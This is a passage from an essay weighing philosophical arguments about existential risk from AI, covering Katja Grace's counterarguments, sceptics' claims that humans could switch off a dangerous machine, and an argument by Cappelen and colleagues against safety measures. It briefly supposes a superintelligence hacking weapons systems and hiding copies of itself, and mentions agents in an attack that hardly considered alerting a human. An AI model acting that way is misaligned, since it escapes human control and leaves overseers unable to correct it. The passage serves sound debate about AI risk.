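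Legislators have paid attention to present harms too. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. Swoboda and colleagues also cite an analysis by Erich Grunewald, who found that Google searches about AI ethics had held steady or risen and that funders had kept supporting organisations in the field.

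This is decent evidence that concern about extinction hasn't crowded out everything else, though attention to present harms might have grown faster without it. Swoboda and colleagues accept that there can be some trade-offs. For example, removing biased material from training data may do a lot to reduce discrimination but nothing to prevent loss of control. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023, so readers may want to compare their argument with one from a source without that connection.

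Newsom's veto also shows that critics of speculation have to speculate. He objected that the bill overlooked smaller, specialised models, which could prove just as disruptive, and that it might hold back innovation. Both are claims about what might happen with technology that nobody had built yet. Roache was right that such decisions need thinking in advance. A lawmaker who refuses to reason about what would follow if AI became much more capable will still end up with a policy, but it will suit only a future in which AI does not advance that far.

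### Sceptics who use the same tools

If the analytic style led people to expect disaster whatever the facts, we would expect sceptics who adopted it to have trouble defending their arguments, and some do. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct a popular argument that serious danger from AI always involves human frailty, such as recklessness, malice or bad regulation. Its proponents say we already have reason to guard against those, so there is little need to study takeovers by superintelligent machines. But researchers working separately could create a dangerous combination of discoveries without anyone being reckless. The sceptic can reply that failing to coordinate is also a frailty. If every harmful use of technology counts as frailty, however, the premise is trivially true, and we might have to study takeovers to guard against the relevant frailties.

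Another popular argument is that people will have many chances to stop a dangerous machine. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer was "don't build one". Blake Richards and his co-authors pointed out that a superintelligence would depend on people for electricity and chips until the whole economy ran without them. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then at Google's parent company, expected people to notice the danger and switch the computers off. As Swoboda and colleagues state it, the argument concludes that humans have the ability to prevent the catastrophe. That could be true even if humans almost certainly won't use that ability. This is also a mere-possibility argument, but it treats the possibility of stopping the machine as a reason for reassurance.

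Their reply has a weakness that Garfinkel would recognise. They start from Bostrom's definition of a superintelligence and infer that it could make money on the markets, break into weapons systems and hide copies of itself. That may be true of a machine that fits the definition, but including persuasion and hacking in the definition doesn't show that anyone will build a machine that can do both.

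Swoboda and colleagues are more convincing about the chance to stop before building one, because they rely on facts there. AI models have gained abilities their developers didn't predict, the developers don't fully understand how the models work, and no leading company joined the pause proposed in 2023. But the last fact shows only how companies responded to a letter, and they might respond differently to a serious failure of their own.

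Grace (2022) makes the best sceptical use of the analytic style, although she takes the danger seriously. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, she divides the case into three claims and looks for gaps in each. The claims are that superhuman AI systems will be goal-directed, that their goals will be very bad for people, and that they will be able to take control.

"Goal-directed", for instance, may mean different things at different points in the argument. A system that always does whatever maximises some quantity has a reason to control anything that affects that quantity. But a thermostat is also goal-directed in a sense, and a household robot could keep a house tidy by following a huge number of "if this, then do that" rules, without ever looking for a surprising new way to do it. Companies want systems that pursue goals to save human effort, but if systems that pursue goals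 relentlessly cause trouble for their owners, companies also have a reason not to build them.

Grace also questions Yudkowsky's claim that human values are fragile. He argued that leaving out a single value, such as our dislike of boredom, could ruin the future. She answers that human faces are fragile in the same sense, because a face without a nose looks terrible. A child drawing from memory might leave out the nose, but image generators trained on many faces almost never do.

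Grace's doubts about control start with two imaginary people. Alice is a genius in the Stone Age who struggles all day to fetch a pot of water, while Bob is an average modern American who can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob owes his power to what other people have discovered and shared. Similarly, the Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann among them. A machine somewhat smarter than any one person may therefore be far weaker than a society. Grace grants that this gap would matter less if AI systems were better than people at absorbing what society knows and at coordinating, which they might be.

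Finally, she rewrites the argument with corporations in place of AI systems. Corporations pursue goals, nobody knows how to give them exactly the right ones, and they can do things that no individual can. They cause real problems, but few people expect them to end humanity. Someone might reply that corporations consist of people, who can refuse to cooperate, but this reply adds a premise that the original argument left out. The premise may be a good one, since hardly any of the agents in the Hugging Face attack considered alerting a human.

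Grace also reasons from the armchair, using examples such as thermostats and noses rather than paperclips, so anyone who dismisses the style as worthless has to dismiss her criticism too. Her list of gaps in the case is unusually useful because she describes how the world would look if each gap mattered. For example, if the pressures towards goal-directed AI were too weak to cause a disaster, she expected demand to be mostly for systems like the image generator DALL-E, which turn an input into an output without trying to bring anything about in the world. Companies now sell agents that work on long tasks by themselves, so this gap is less reassuring than it was, though these agents are still far from maximising a single quantity. She concluded that existential risk from AI was a reasonable concern, but she couldn't see how anyone would come to think it overwhelmingly likely.

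### An argument against safety work

The analytic style can also produce a conclusion that hardly anyone on either side wants. In *AI Safety*, subtitled "A Climb to Armageddon?", Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025) begin with a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. If we give it to her, she will climb higher and fall further, so we shouldn't. They then make a similar argument about AI:

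1. A safety failure will certainly occur.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the world to be.
3. With safety measures, we should expect AI to be more powerful when it first fails.
4. If we expect an action to make things worse, we shouldn't do it.

Conclusion: we shouldn't provide safety measures.

They define a failure roughly as an event that directly kills at least 10,000 people. They don't object to sterilising surgical instruments, because clean scalpels don't become more dangerous over time.

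The argument depends heavily on its first premise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that without safety measures a failure is certain and will kill 10,000 people. With them, a failure would kill 50,000 but has only a 10 percent chance of happening. The expected number of deaths falls from 10,000 to 5,000. If failure is otherwise certain, measures that make it five times as deadly are still worth having if they bring its probability below one in five.

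Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can improve that much, because every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices. They add that near-perfect safety requires ever greater precision, while a powerful system can do damage at random. Even if safety and danger were evenly matched on average, danger would sometimes exceed safety.

They also argue that limiting the damage can backfire if it makes the time of failure less predictable. Suppose the damage equals the square of the number of years before failure, so a failure in year 10 does 100 units of damage. If failure is equally likely in year 5 or year 15, the average date is the same, but the expected damage is 125 units.

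The second premise is harder to defend. Cappelen and colleagues discuss a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000. We can save only the village. If we do, the first attack will kill 30,000 people instead of 2,000, but the total will fall from 432,000 to 430,000. So the first disaster can be worse even though the overall outcome is better. They reply that AI is less predictable than the terrorist, and that an early disaster might prompt people to prevent later ones. It may, but that's an empirical claim about how people respond to disasters, and we can't infer it from the story about the climber.

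Someone who shared *AI Safety* on LessWrong objected that it overlooks pausing or stopping, the main measure many safety advocates want. A pause is like telling the climber to stay where she is, which doesn't make her fall from higher up, so the third premise is false of a pause. The objection limits the argument but doesn't refute it. Cappelen and colleagues mention a ban on some AI research as a possible consequence of their view. Their reasoning is most troubling for safeguards that make a system look safe enough to keep scaling up.

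They present the paper as a puzzle and remark that much interesting philosophy consists of apparently sound reasoning to a very implausible conclusion. Anyone who dislikes the conclusion has to choose a premise to reject. They also admit that it is often unclear how their categories apply to safety researchers' work, so Garfinkel's complaint about abstract concepts applies to them too.

Many people who worry about AI will feel sure that the argument about the climber has a false premise before they can say which. A sceptic may feel the same way about the argument that AI will disempower humanity, and it would be unfair to allow only one side this response. Whether it is reasonable depends on what supports the feeling. Engineers have long experience of safety measures that prevented more deaths than they caused, which gives us some reason to distrust the argument about the climber. AI may,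 however, differ from other technologies in the way that argument claims. Nobody has comparable experience of living alongside machines more capable than people, so a feeling that such machines couldn't take control is much weaker evidence.
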